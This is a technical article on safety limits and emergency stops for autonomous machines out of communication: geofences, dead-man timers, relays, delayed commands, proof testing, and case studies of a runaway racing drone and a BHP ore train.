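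The bulldozer never left its permitted area, so the inner geofence did not stop it. A damaged sensor had disabled the excavator's tracking unit, so the excavator's position was not available to the bulldozers or their remote operator. The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance equipment as a possible safeguard, but the mine had decided it wasn't reasonably practicable.

Afterwards, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that triggers an alert when a bulldozer comes within 25 metres and stops the bulldozer if it comes within 20 metres. At a closing speed of 10 km/h, a bulldozer covers the 5 metres between these limits in 1.8 seconds. People therefore have little time to act on the alert, so the automatic stop has to work. The mine also gave everyone entering the area a portable device that stops all the bulldozers within 400 metres.

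According to the regulator, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the area with these systems in place. Doing without them seems questionable. Windrows can have gaps, but they work without a signal. The new circles need satellite positions and working electronics on both machines, and the excavator's electronics had already failed once.

A geofence confines autonomous machines to an area but doesn't stop people from entering it, so mines also need to control access. In June 2026, the Government of British Columbia reported that two unauthorised vehicles had entered an autonomous operating zone without the required protection.

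### Depth, height, speed, time and energy

Other limits work in the same way as a geofence: the machine measures something, predicts how far it will overshoot and acts before it reaches the limit. An old engineering mission file from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, MBARI's *Deprecated/Engineering/depthLimit.xml*, combines several of them for an AUV:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Working depth | 300 m |
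| Maximum depth | 310 m |
| Minimum height above the seabed | 10 m |
| Minimum distance offshore | 3 km |
| Time without contact | 60 minutes |
| Mission time | 6 hours |

Depth is the easiest of these limits to enforce. The vehicle measures it directly from water pressure, so the error doesn't grow with distance as it does in dead reckoning. MBARI's file includes a reminder to operators to set separate depths for stopping and for aborting the mission. A vehicle sinking at half a metre per second has 20 seconds to level off between 300 and 310 metres.

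A minimum height above the seabed is harder to enforce, because the seabed can rise ahead of the vehicle. At 1.5 metres per second, an AUV 10 metres above the bottom would hit a 45-degree slope in under seven seconds. A sonar pointing straight down would give no warning of a cliff. A vehicle that reaches its depth or height limit usually goes up, which under an ice shelf can lead to the kind of loss described earlier.

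Some vehicles need a minimum speed as well as a maximum. A torpedo-shaped AUV steers with fins, which need water flowing past them, so it can lose control if it goes too slowly. The *OperationalLimits* message format, which the LSTS laboratory at the University of Porto developed for marine robots, has fields for both speed limits, along with depth, height, area and the rate of climb or descent.

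A limit on mission time guards against faults that the other limits miss. For an 80-kilometre mission in 2007, MBARI expected the vehicle to take 18 hours and set the timer to 24. The six spare hours allow for currents and delays, but a lost vehicle could travel another 27 kilometres in that time at the planned average speed of 1.24 metres per second.

The energy limit has to trip while the machine still has enough charge to get home. An AUV at distance d from home, moving through the water at speed v against a current c, needs

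t = d / (v − c)

to return. A simple rule such as "turn back at half charge" can strand it. With an eight-hour battery, a speed of 1.5 metres per second and a current of 0.5 metres per second behind it, the vehicle will be 28.8 kilometres out after four hours. On the way back it makes only 1 metre per second over the ground, so the battery runs out halfway home. It should have turned after two hours and 40 minutes, with two-thirds of its charge left, and earlier still to keep a reserve.

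### What the farm standard requires

For farm machinery, the relevant standard is ISO 18497-3, *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, published in July 2024. It covers systems that prevent a machine from unintentionally leaving its autonomous operating zone. It groups its design principles under boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. It also covers labelling and the information that manufacturers must give users, including any remaining risks.

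The draft that ISO circulated in December 2022 spells out what boundary detection involves. Manufacturers must prevent a machine from missing a boundary, detecting it too late, mistaking it for something else or placing it in the wrong position. The draft gives typical causes of each error:

- Crops, dust or fog can hide the boundary.
- On uneven ground, a laser scanner may point at the sky or the soil.
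- Some sensors miss a "negative" boundary such as a hole.
- Other software on the same computer can slow detection down.
- Satellite errors and reflected signals can shift the estimated position.

The draft deals separately with virtual fences, buried wires and fixed paths, but many of the same clauses apply to all three. Operators may adjust settings only within the range the manufacturer has defined. Detection must be good enough to reduce risk as much as the manufacturer's risk assessment requires.

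The standard sets out these principles but leaves detailed requirements to risk assessments and to standards for particular machines. The margin calculation above is one way to turn the principles into a distance. The zone itself is outside the standard's scope, so the standard doesn't guard against a farmer drawing the boundary across a footpath. That division makes sense, since a manufacturer can't inspect every field, but it leaves the farmer to avoid one of the simplest mistakes. The standard also excludes forestry and public roads. A table in the European edition lists stopping among the requirements of EU machinery law that the standard does not cover, so a manufacturer has to look elsewhere for the rules on the stop that the geofence triggers.

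### Giving the limit its own device

The simplest place for a geofence is in the navigation software, which already has the machine's position and planned route. A geofence there adds no weight and can steer the machine smoothly away from the boundary. But a fault in that software can send the machine the wrong way and disable the geofence at the same time.

NASA's Safeguard is a separate device on a drone that works independently of the autopilot. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes how it enforces rules set before the flight, such as areas to stay inside or avoid, speed limits and height limits. NASA says the device can first prompt the drone to stop and find another route, then prompt it to make an emergency landing, and finally cut the power.

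A drone that loses power keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, a drone that lost power while flying at 15 metres per second, 100 metres up, would land about 68 metres further on. From 25 metres up, it would travel half as far. Safeguard therefore has to act well before the drone reaches the boundary, and it estimates this falling path when it predicts a violation, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. Its designers have also formally verified its algorithms, which means proving mathematically that they meet their specification. This is much easier for a small device with one function than for a whole autopilot.

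The prototype weighs about a pound (0.45 kilograms), though its hardware had not yet been optimised. Adding that weight to the 2-kilogram drone in the earlier example would raise the power needed to hover by about 36%, because hovering power increases faster than weight, and cut the flight time by about a quarter. Someone must also keep a second copy of the boundary up to date. A false alarm that cuts the power destroys a healthy drone but only stops a tractor unnecessarily, so the case for a separate device that cuts power is stronger on the ground than in the air. Some underground mines already separate the two functions. Holmes Safety Association's *Autonomous Vehicles in Mining* (2023) describes driverless loaders with an independent system that monitors the working area and the communication link, and shuts down the automation if conditions become unsafe.

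A separate device can fail along with the navigation software if they share inputs. Suppose the software lets a machine cross the boundary once in 1,000 missions, and the device misses one crossing in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, the machine gets out once in a million missions. But if both rely on the same satellite signals, and false signals carry the machine across once in 10,000 missions, it will get out about 100 times as often. A mistake in a shared map has the same effect. Giving the device its own way of measuring position may therefore help more than giving it a separate processor.

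### DJI's move from no-fly zones to warnings

The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones would not take off in restricted areas, such as those around airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlocking licence from the company. In January 2025, DJI replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings in the pilot's app, based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (DJI, 2025). It had begun a similar change in Europe a year earlier. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that the company extended the change to its remaining markets from 17 November 2025, with agricultural drones to follow from December.

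DJI argues that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and have chosen not to make geofencing compulsory, despite having had over a decade to do so. Its old zones didn't always match the FAA's. Pilots who already had official permission still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, which could delay emergency services. DJI also says the change in Europe brought no evidence of increased risk, but it gives no figures. Its claim that the system was always meant for education and not enforcement is hard to accept, since it stopped drones from taking off.

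Critics said DJI was giving up an important safeguard. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* points out that keeping out of restricted areas is now entirely up to the operator. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots can bypass the warning, and questions whether all of them will follow the rules. It cites an unauthorised DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles on 9 January. The collision shows how much harm one pilot can do, but it happened four days before the US change took effect, so if anything it shows that the old geofence didn't stop everyone, not that the change made flying more dangerous.

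DJI's argument is reasonable for a drone whose pilot can read the warning and act on it, but not for a machine out of contact, where nobody receives the warning. The delays DJI describes are still a problem for any enforced boundary, because someone will eventually have a good reason to cross it. The Wilpinjong mine's new system is a better compromise than removing the limit. It lets an operator override a proximity stop for 30 seconds to recover a bulldozer, after which the limit applies again.

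## Correcting or retaking a machine that has gone out of reach

Timers and geofences can halt a machine that nobody can reach, but they can't correct it. To do that, an operator has to find out where the machine is, get a command to it and learn whether it carried the command out. The most direct way to do this is over a second link. Without one, operators can extend the first link with relays, send commands that will arrive late, or wait for the machine's next planned check-in. If nothing gets through, somebody may have to go out and physically stop the machine.

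### A second link

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. It was meant to return to base if it lost contact, but it veered north-west instead (FlightGlobal, 2010). It flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into restricted airspace near Washington. The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter to land at a nearby airfield.

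The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently arrived as the helicopter was about to start its lost-contact routine and made it abandon the routine. The Register was relaying other reports, so this detail is less certain than the rest. If it is right, the command cancelled the safe behaviour without giving anyone control of the helicopter. A designer can prevent this by keeping the routine running until the link has worked steadily for several seconds and an operator has explicitly cancelled the routine.

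The second ground station would not have helped if the fault had been in a receiver that both stations relied on.

The rescue robot Quince surveyed the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011 with a cable as its only communications link. Its developers had replaced its radio with the cable because high-frequency radio doesn't reach far inside the plant. In October the cable snagged during a survey of the Unit 2 reactor building, stranding the robot on the third floor, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Arahata (2016), in *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, lists the changes that the plant's owner, TEPCO, wanted afterwards, including an automatic cable winder and a backup radio.

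The winder addresses the cause of the accident. The radio is probably less useful than it sounds, because Nuclear Engineering International also reports that Quince can't receive wireless signals inside the reactor buildings. It might work if a second robot carried a transmitter up to the same floor. Other robots were lost in this way too. Asama (2024), a University of Tokyo roboticist, lists communication failures, operating errors and radiation damage as direct causes of failure among robots that nobody could recover from the plant.

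A slow backup link can still be useful, because a command such as "come back" is a very short message. One team showed this in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency in which robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes the team's radios, which had a range of roughly 300 metres, and an additional long-range link that the operator could use to call back robots that had gone farther.

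### Relays, and robots that return by themselves

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had its robots build their own network. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes wheeled robots that carried six small radios each and four-legged ones that carried two. When the signal became too weak, a robot dropped a radio to act as a relay, unless the radio's coverage would largely overlap that of one already in place. If the release mechanism was then blocked from closing, the radio had jammed, and the robot dropped another.

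In *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), walking robots drop their communication relays when a human supervisor tells them to. The supervisor may choose better places than the robot would, but must give the order while the robot can still receive it.

Every relay is also something that can break. If each of six relays in a single chain has a 2% chance of failing during a run, the whole chain survives about 89% of the time. CoSTAR's robots therefore also had a way of going back for a signal. They marked points on a shared map with the signal-to-noise ratio measured or predicted there. When a robot had accumulated too much unsent data, it broke off exploring and followed these steps:

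1. It headed for the nearest point with a ratio of at least 20 decibels, meaning a signal 100 times as strong as the noise.
2. If its backlog fell below 200 kilobytes on the way, it went back to exploring.
3. Otherwise it waited at the point until the backlog cleared.
4. If the backlog had not shrunk after 60 seconds, which could mean a congested network, it moved to a strong point closer to the base.

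This rule was designed to deliver findings and is a poor basis for control. A robot that has found nothing has little to send, so the rule doesn't bring it back, even when the supervisor urgently wants to redirect it. In tests in a limestone mine, CoSTAR also used a time limit. A robot out of range for more than 10 minutes retraced its path until it regained contact. The supervisor can then correct the robot within about 20 minutes of losing contact if it returns as fast as it went out, the route is still open, and the relays still work.

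Another team, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, came to rely more on robots returning than on radio relays. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) explains that the team's robots originally laid a long chain of radios behind them. The team stopped developing that fixed network and instead gave the robots enough autonomy to work out of range and bring back what they had found.

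In its recent drone flights at Fukushima, TEPCO took the opposite approach and kept the machines where the signal was good. Its *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) describes 95-gram drones that flew inside the steel and concrete vessel around the Unit 3 reactor. Reception was poor on the side opposite the radio, probably because water in the vessel absorbed the signal, so the operators didn't fly there. They made 21 flights over 11 days without a crash, but had to leave some pipework in that area uninspected. A drone couldn't practically spend 10 minutes out of contact before turning back, because its battery lasts only about 13 minutes.

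For the inspection of Unit 1 two years earlier, TEPCO planned to use a snake-like robot as a radio relay for the drones (TEPCO, 2024). On the second day, the robot couldn't get into position because its cable caught on a bracket. TEPCO's *Unit 1 Primary Containment Vessel Internal Investigation (Non-submerged area)* (2024) reports that the company postponed the remaining flights for two weeks while it fixed the problem. The delay was much less serious than losing the relay while a drone was in the air would have been.

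### How the contest stopped its robots

The Subterranean Challenge sent robots beyond radio range on purpose, and people still had to collect them afterwards. DARPA's *SubT Challenge Finals Rules* required three emergency stops:

| Stop | Who could use it | Which machines needed it | Time allowed to come to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the team's wireless stop | The team | All | 30 s for one machine, 60 s for all those in range |
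| Tier 2: wireless stop for recovery | DARPA staff on the course | Those over 0.5 kg | 30 s |
| Tier 3: red button on the machine | Anyone beside it | Those over 10 kg | 5 s |

Thirty seconds is a long time in a mine or a factory. A robot moving at 1 metre per second could cover 30 metres before it had to be still.

The two wireless stops were active stops, and the team's had to work only within communication range. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) specifies that the recovery receiver raises the voltage on one pin when it receives a stop signal, and a low voltage means normal running. A dead receiver or a broken wire therefore looks the same as permission to move. Switching the receiver off and on also clears the stop, which IEC's standard for wireless controls forbids. These choices suited a contest about exploring without contact, on a course closed to everyone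 except DARPA's staff, but they would be a bad model for a mine where road crews and mechanics work in the same area as the machines.

CoSTAR wired its robots more cautiously. Agha and colleagues describe a safety relay that cuts the robot's power unless all three inputs to an AND gate are on. Two inputs come from the red button and the third comes from a microcontroller that handles both the radio stop and the software stop. If the microcontroller hung with its output on, neither remote stop would work, but the button still would.

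### Commands that arrive late

A command sent by sound under water takes 2 seconds to travel 3 kilometres, and the acknowledgement takes another 2. Either message may also get lost, which is a bigger difficulty.

Suppose each message gets through 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the operator sends a command three times. The vehicle receives at least one copy 97% of the time, but the operator receives an acknowledgement only 87% of the time. About 10% of the time, therefore, the vehicle has obeyed the command but the operator doesn't know it and will probably send it again. Commands therefore have to be safe to repeat. A vehicle can receive "go to 60 metres depth" five times without harm, but five copies of "climb 10 metres" could raise it 50 metres.

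A command can also arrive after the reason for it has gone. Suppose an AUV 3 kilometres from its ship is heading for a fishing net, and the operator orders it to turn east. Ship noise drowns out the order, the modem keeps resending it, and a copy gets through ten minutes later. By then the vehicle has moved 900 metres, and turning east may take it into the net.

A time stamp lets the vehicle work out how old the order is and ignore it if a newer one has already arrived. The order also needs an expiry time, which depends on how quickly the operator's information goes out of date. If turning east is safe only within 100 metres of the last reported position, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second leaves that area after 67 seconds. If the position report takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator thinks for 30 seconds, and the reply takes about 3 seconds to send and travel, only about half a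 minute remains for repeating the order. The expiry time has to be counted from the position report, because counting from when the operator pressed "send" would leave out the half minute that had already passed.

Even a fresh order can be wrong if the vehicle has just turned to avoid a rock. The operator can guard against this by including the assumption in the order, for example "turn east if you are still heading north". If the vehicle is no longer heading north, it should reject the order and report the rejection. The vehicle must also stop carrying out an order when that order expires, as the rubbish-bin robots in New York showed.

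These additions take little time to send, even on a slow link. A time of day to the nearest second takes 17 bits and an expiry in minutes perhaps 8, so together they add 0.3 seconds at 80 bits per second. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be off by less than 2 seconds after a day. An order to halt can expire much later than an order to turn, because a late halt usually does no harm. An order to surface has to expire before the vehicle reaches ice.

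Impossible Metals, a seabed-mining company, says that if bad weather or a fire made its ship unavailable, the ship would send its robots acoustic commands to change course or to hold in place until the weather had passed. In extreme cases, a second ship would resume the operation. These are the company's stated plans, not trial results.

A ship on fire may be able to send a hold order but not follow it up, so the order should also state how long to hold, how much battery to keep in reserve and who may release the robot from the hold. Impossible Metals has a final measure that needs no command. If a robot can't rise, it drops the load in its hopper. If it has no power to do that, a fuse corrodes through after about a week and a half and releases the load. A locating beacon has its own power supply.

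### Planned check-ins

A machine that can't receive commands while it works can still pause at agreed times to listen for them. The interval between check-ins limits how long a mistake can continue. A glider that surfaces every six hours and moves at 0.4 metres per second can go 8.6 kilometres the wrong way before anybody can correct it.

Checking in more often takes time away from the work. An AUV at a depth of 3,000 metres that climbs and dives at half a metre per second needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to surface and return. If its ship stays overhead, the AUV can check in by sound in a few seconds, but the ship can't do anything else meanwhile.

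The designer must also decide what the machine does if nobody answers its check-in. Carrying on makes the check-in useless as a control, because a machine with a broken receiver would run to the end of its mission uncorrected. Waiting for an answer could leave it stuck until its battery ran out. A sensible compromise is for the machine to carry on after one missed check-in and head for the recovery point after the second.

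When the machine misses a check-in, its operators can start searching from its last known position. An AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second in still water will be within 5.4 kilometres of that position after an hour, an area of 92 square kilometres. After six hours the area is about 3,300 square kilometres. Long intervals between check-ins therefore make a lost machine much harder to find, as well as slower to correct.

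### When somebody has to stop it by force

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was on course to leave the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. It hit a mountainside, and no injuries were reported. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to bring it down came only after the Air Force had tried every way of regaining control. The pilot of an F-15E fighter fired a missile at the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the drone was heading for Tajikistan.

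The Air Force's statement does not give a cause for the loss of control. It does show that this last resort needed an armed aircraft close enough to catch the drone before it reached the border, and empty ground underneath, both of which were available in a war zone.

Neither was so readily available when the Fire Scout flew towards Washington eleven months later. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that commanders considered whether to shoot it down or let it run out of fuel and hope it fell in a farmer's field. The air defence command was about to send up F-16 fighters when the operators regained control after 20 minutes. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who led that command, said they had not been close to shooting. But they were still going through the options while the helicopter was in the air.

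How long they had is easy to estimate. Covering 37 kilometres in 20 minutes is an average of about 110 km/h. The Navy said the helicopter never came within 64 kilometres of the capital, a distance it could have covered in another 35 minutes. Any time the fighters needed to take off and reach it would have come out of those 35 minutes. In general, the time left for trying to restore the link is

t = d / v − i,

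where d is the distance to the place the machine must not reach, v its speed and i the time needed to intercept it. For a drone 100 kilometres from a border at 300 km/h, with a fighter 12 minutes away, that leaves 8 minutes.

Operators can do this calculation before the flight, and also decide who gives the order and where the wreck may fall. If t is negative for part of the route, interception can't protect that part, and the aircraft needs a different route or an independent onboard device that can end the flight. The same planning applies on the ground, where BHP had to derail its runaway ore train deliberately in 2018. A mine needs to build earth banks and escape lanes in advance because it can't improvise them while a 400-tonne truck is rolling.

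### Who is in command

Some ways of retaking a machine involve a second person or a second control station, so two people may give it different orders. DARPA avoided this in its contest by letting only one member of each team, the Human Supervisor, send wireless commands to robots on the course. Safety Officers could trigger the team's wireless stop to protect people in the starting area. They could also land a drone that threatened somebody there, but couldn't take control of a drone that had entered the course.

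If a Safety Officer stopped a robot on the course, it had to stay inactive for the rest of the run, whereas a stop by the Human Supervisor could be reset. This rule kept Safety Officers from becoming extra operators, but it also penalized the team for a stop. A mine should not copy this penalty, since nobody who sees a person in danger should have to weigh the consequences of stopping a machine.

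Handing over command can be risky. Aerotech News describes the loss of a remotely piloted US Air Force aircraft in November 2015. A generator part failed about 80 minutes into the flight, and the crew asked a nearby team to take over. The aircraft stalled as soon as the second team assumed control. The first crew took back control, but all three flight control assemblies had failed, and the aircraft crashed. The equipment failures may well have caused a crash even without the handover, but a new operator should still see the machine's current state and match its control settings before taking over.

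On a slow link, the machine also needs a way to tell who is in command now. Suppose one ship orders a seabed robot north, then hands over to a second ship, which orders it south. A delayed copy of the first order may arrive last. If every command carries a number that goes up at each handover, the robot can reject any command with an old number.

The first ship might also lose contact with the second before it can hand over command. One solution is for the first ship's authority to expire after, say, 30 minutes unless that ship renews it. The second ship can then take over after 30 minutes plus a small allowance for clock error, and the first ship can detect from its own clock that its authority has expired, even if the two can't communicate. The drawback is that nobody can redirect the robot during the wait.

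That delay is acceptable for a new route but not for a halt. Any authorised person should be able to halt the machine at once, even if someone else is in command, as long as halting is safe for that machine. Releasing it should require the agreement of whoever stopped it, because that person may have seen something the commander can't see.

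## Testing the stop, and three stops that failed

Radio stops, dead-man timers and geofences rarely have to stop a machine, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for months. If a relay in a haul truck's only stop circuit welds shut, the truck still drives normally. Operators discover the fault either at the next test or when someone presses the stop button and the truck keeps going.

### How likely an idle stop is to fail

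Let λ be the rate at which a stop develops hidden dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. Straight after a test that finds every fault, the chance of a hidden one is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while the number is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line to λT just before the next test, and its average over the interval is

P ≈ λT / 2.

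This is the average probability that the stop fails on demand. The calculation here uses a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the middle of the range for PL c, and counts all 8,760 hours in a year because contacts corrode in parked trucks too. The average is 0.9% with yearly tests and 0.07% with monthly tests. In a fleet of 100 trucks tested yearly, roughly one truck on any given day has a stop that won't work, and nobody knows which.

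Only hidden faults count towards λ, which leaves out any that halt the truck at once, like a broken wire in a de-energise-to-stop circuit.

A second channel helps much less than it first appears to, because some causes disable both channels together, such as water in a shared box, a bad batch of relays or a technician who makes the same wiring mistake twice. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have a fault is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. If β is the share of faults with a shared cause, those faults add βλT/2 to that average.

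| Arrangement | Average chance of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.9% |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.07% |
| Two independent channels, tested yearly | 0.01% |
| Two channels with 10% shared causes, tested yearly | 0.1% |

Shared causes account for about 90% of the last figure, so making either channel more elaborate would barely change it. Testing the channels six months apart would help more, as long as a fault in one prompts a check of the other. A shared fault could then last no more than six months, and the figure would fall to about 0.05%.

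The formula also assumes that the test catches every fault. Suppose the mine's test catches only 90% of faults, because a technician presses the button on a parked truck and never checks the brakes under load. The remaining 10% build up for as long as the truck is in service. Over ten years they add 0.9 percentage points to the average, however often the mine repeats the test. Running this test monthly then does no better than running a perfect test once a year.

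A mine can compare its assumed λ with its own records. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 100 trucks should develop one or two hidden faults a year. If technicians find six, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low, because at that rate six or more would occur in fewer than one year in 100. The comparison works only if technicians record what they find before they clean or repair anything.

This arithmetic does not cover a stop that works as its designers intended but not as its users expect. Such a stop can pass every routine test and then fail every time a particular situation arises. Investigators found mistakes of this kind, along with poor wiring and maintenance, in the cases of a drone, an ore train and an undersea oil well. The train had a driver and the well's blowout preventer is not a robot, but both cases are included because investigators examined their automatic stops in depth.

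### A drone that climbed to 8,000 feet

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda flew a 95-kilogram prototype racing drone for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the drone's two radio links. The pilot steered over one, at 915 MHz. If that link failed, the flight controller levelled the drone and froze the throttle at its last setting. Someone then had to use the kill switch, which worked over the other link, at 433 MHz, and cut power to the flight controller so that the motors stopped and the drone fell.

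The kill switch was an energise-to-stop circuit, meaning it needed power to stop the drone. Its relay fed the flight controller unless the kill switch's receiver opened the relay, so a flat battery or a loose wire in the kill switch left the drone flying. Alauda chose this arrangement so that a faulty kill switch couldn't bring down a working drone. To trigger it, a spotter typed a command into a laptop with a bare transmitter board hanging from it on a USB cable. The link was one-way, so the crew couldn't tell in flight whether the kill switch was still in contact.

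The crew tested the kill switch before takeoff, and it worked. About 65 seconds into the flight, the drone levelled off during a turn without a command from the pilot. The pilot alerted the crew member with the laptop, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. With its throttle frozen, the drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

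That was largely luck. The drone flew for about six minutes after the pilot lost control. In that time, a steady 15-knot wind could have carried it 2.8 kilometres, roughly the distance from the aerodrome to the city of Chichester. The small battery also helped by limiting how long the drone could fly. The AAIB mentions a 25-kilogram drone whose operators lost control of it in Latvia in 2020 with enough fuel on board for 90 hours. It was found in a tree 13 days later.

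The AAIB could not establish why the pilot's link failed, but thought the likely cause was either radio interference or a fault in the onboard equipment. The radio settings make interference plausible. Alauda had used a transmitter power of 1 watt on all its flights in Australia. At Goodwood it used 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of that, and had flown with that setting only once before, the previous day. Over open ground, the signal at 150 metres was therefore only as strong as a 1-watt signal would have been at 1.5 kilometres. The AAIB still expected it to reach far enough for this flight, but the lower power left less margin against interference from other transmitters. Mobile networks and short-range devices could also have been using the link's frequency, 915 MHz, which British rules did not allow Alauda to use in the air. The aerodrome's own beacon and voice radio were on frequencies too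 far from 915 MHz to be likely sources of interference.

Interference at 915 MHz would not explain why a kill switch at 433 MHz failed as well. The kill switch may have stopped working unnoticed after takeoff. A shared cause is also possible because, although the two systems used different frequencies and batteries, both receivers sat in one box. The crew had taken the box from another drone after a hard landing the day before and had not inspected it in detail. The kill switch was built on a prototyping board with jumper wires, and a single loose wire could disable it. Nobody had tested the boards for vibration. In the wreckage, the investigators found that the relay and a battery lead had come off the board. Once they reattached these parts, the switch worked every time. The crash itself may have knocked them off, so this does little to show whether they came loose in flight.

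Alauda's own accounts don't settle the question either. The company first told the regulator that the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was not what happened. After a later investigation, the company blamed a frequency conflict, probably caused by incorrect radio settings, and admitted that the kill switch was not robust.

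The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed, because the drone would have fallen inside an area that was supposed to be clear of people. That seems right for this flight, although it would be the wrong choice for a drone above a crowd. The conclusion also depends on the pilot keeping to the speed limit. A drone that loses power 20 metres up at the permitted 11 metres per second lands 22 metres further on. At the 25 metres per second this one reached, the distance is 50 metres, which exceeds the 45-metre width of the safety buffer even before adding the time a spotter needs to type a command.

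Alauda could have tied the drone down, started its motors and run two tests, one switching off the pilot's transmitter and the other disconnecting the kill switch's battery. The motors would have kept turning both times. Alauda already knew this, but the Civil Aviation Authority might not have approved the flight if its staff had watched the tests. They had approved it from documents, without inspecting the drone. One of those documents said that a drone without pilot input would "lose altitude gradually and crash land", which was true only once the drone's own battery was flat.

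The pre-flight test showed only that the kill switch worked on the ground. Finding whatever disabled it would have taken a more realistic test. Alauda's staff walked the control box around the edge of the flying area and saw a strong signal throughout, but they checked only the pilot's link, with the box outside the aluminium frame that might have shielded it. They needed to send the kill command from the crew's position to a complete drone at each edge of the area, after running its motors long enough to shake the wiring.

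### A train whose brakes held for an hour

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) describes an automatic stop that worked and then undid itself. The train, which belonged to the mining company BHP, was 2.9 kilometres long, weighed 42,500 tonnes, and had 268 ore cars and two braking systems.

The older system uses a pipe of compressed air that runs the length of the train. A drop in pressure applies the brakes, so a burst pipe stops the train. BHP had added an electronic system. A cable carries commands to a device on each car, which applies that car's air brakes while the pipe stays full. If the cable breaks, the devices apply the brakes automatically, and those behind the break then run on batteries. After 60 minutes with no power and no signal from the lead locomotive, they shut down and return control of the brakes to the air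 pipe. The brakes then stay on if the pipe is empty and release if it is full.

An American railway standard specifies this shutdown, partly to save the batteries of parked or disconnected cars. On a hill, somebody therefore has to empty the pipe within the hour. Under BHP's instructions, the driver had to do this before leaving the cab, by moving the brake handle to its emergency position.

| Time on 5 November 2018 | Event |
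|---|---|
| 03:38 | A cable connector near the front separates, and the brakes apply |
| 03:40 | The train stops on a 1.5% downhill slope |
| 03:53 | The driver leaves the cab to apply handbrakes, with the pipe still full |
| 04:38 | The devices behind the break shut down and release the brakes |
| 04:40 | The train rolls away with nobody on board |
| 05:26 | The train derails at 144 km/h |

On that slope, gravity pulled the train downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 640 tonnes, and holding it required the handbrake on every car. The driver, working alone in the dark, had applied somewhat more than 100 handbrakes in 45 minutes. At that rate, securing the whole train would have taken nearly two hours. A maintenance crew came to help but started on the wrong train. The ATSB reports that the crew would have been too late even if they had started on the right one.

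BHP also had an automatic protection system to stop a train that rolled away. It requested braking when it detected the movement, and again when the train passed a red signal and when it exceeded its speed limit. None of the requests had any effect, because they went to the electronic braking system, which could no longer reach most of the cars, and the protection system had no way to empty the air pipe. The train reached 162 km/h on a line where the limit for loaded trains was 60 km/h. After about 91 kilometres, the controllers deliberately derailed it by setting the points to switch it to the other track while it was moving too fast to stay on the rails. The derailment destroyed 245 ore cars, two locomotives and 2 kilometres of track, but hurt nobody.

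The protection system looked like a second channel but used the same cable as the first. For this fault, β was 100%.

BHP had received a clear warning 19 months earlier. On 27 March 2017, another loaded train stopped near the same place after the same kind of fault, and its driver also left the pipe full, but the train did not run away. The next day, maintenance staff deliberately disconnected a cable and found that the brakes released as the batteries began to fail. The supplier then told them about the 60-minute shutdown. An even earlier hint came during trials, when devices running on batteries began to cut out after about 11 hours.

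The staff had found the problem, and nine days after the incident BHP issued an instruction to move the handle. But BHP put the new action in the same sentence as two old ones, printed all three in red, and gave no reason for the change. The driver of the runaway train said BHP had never told drivers about the 60 minutes. BHP did not add moving the handle to its list of critical safeguards, so its regular reviews never checked whether drivers did it.

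After the derailment, BHP reviewed 14 cases in which a similar fault had taken more than an hour to fix, and found that the driver had not moved the handle in nine of them. Excluding the accident itself, drivers failed to move it in eight of 13 cases, or 62%, whereas HSE assumes a failure rate of one in ten. With only 13 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, and long stoppages may not be typical. But even 30% is far too high when moving the handle is the only thing preventing a runaway.

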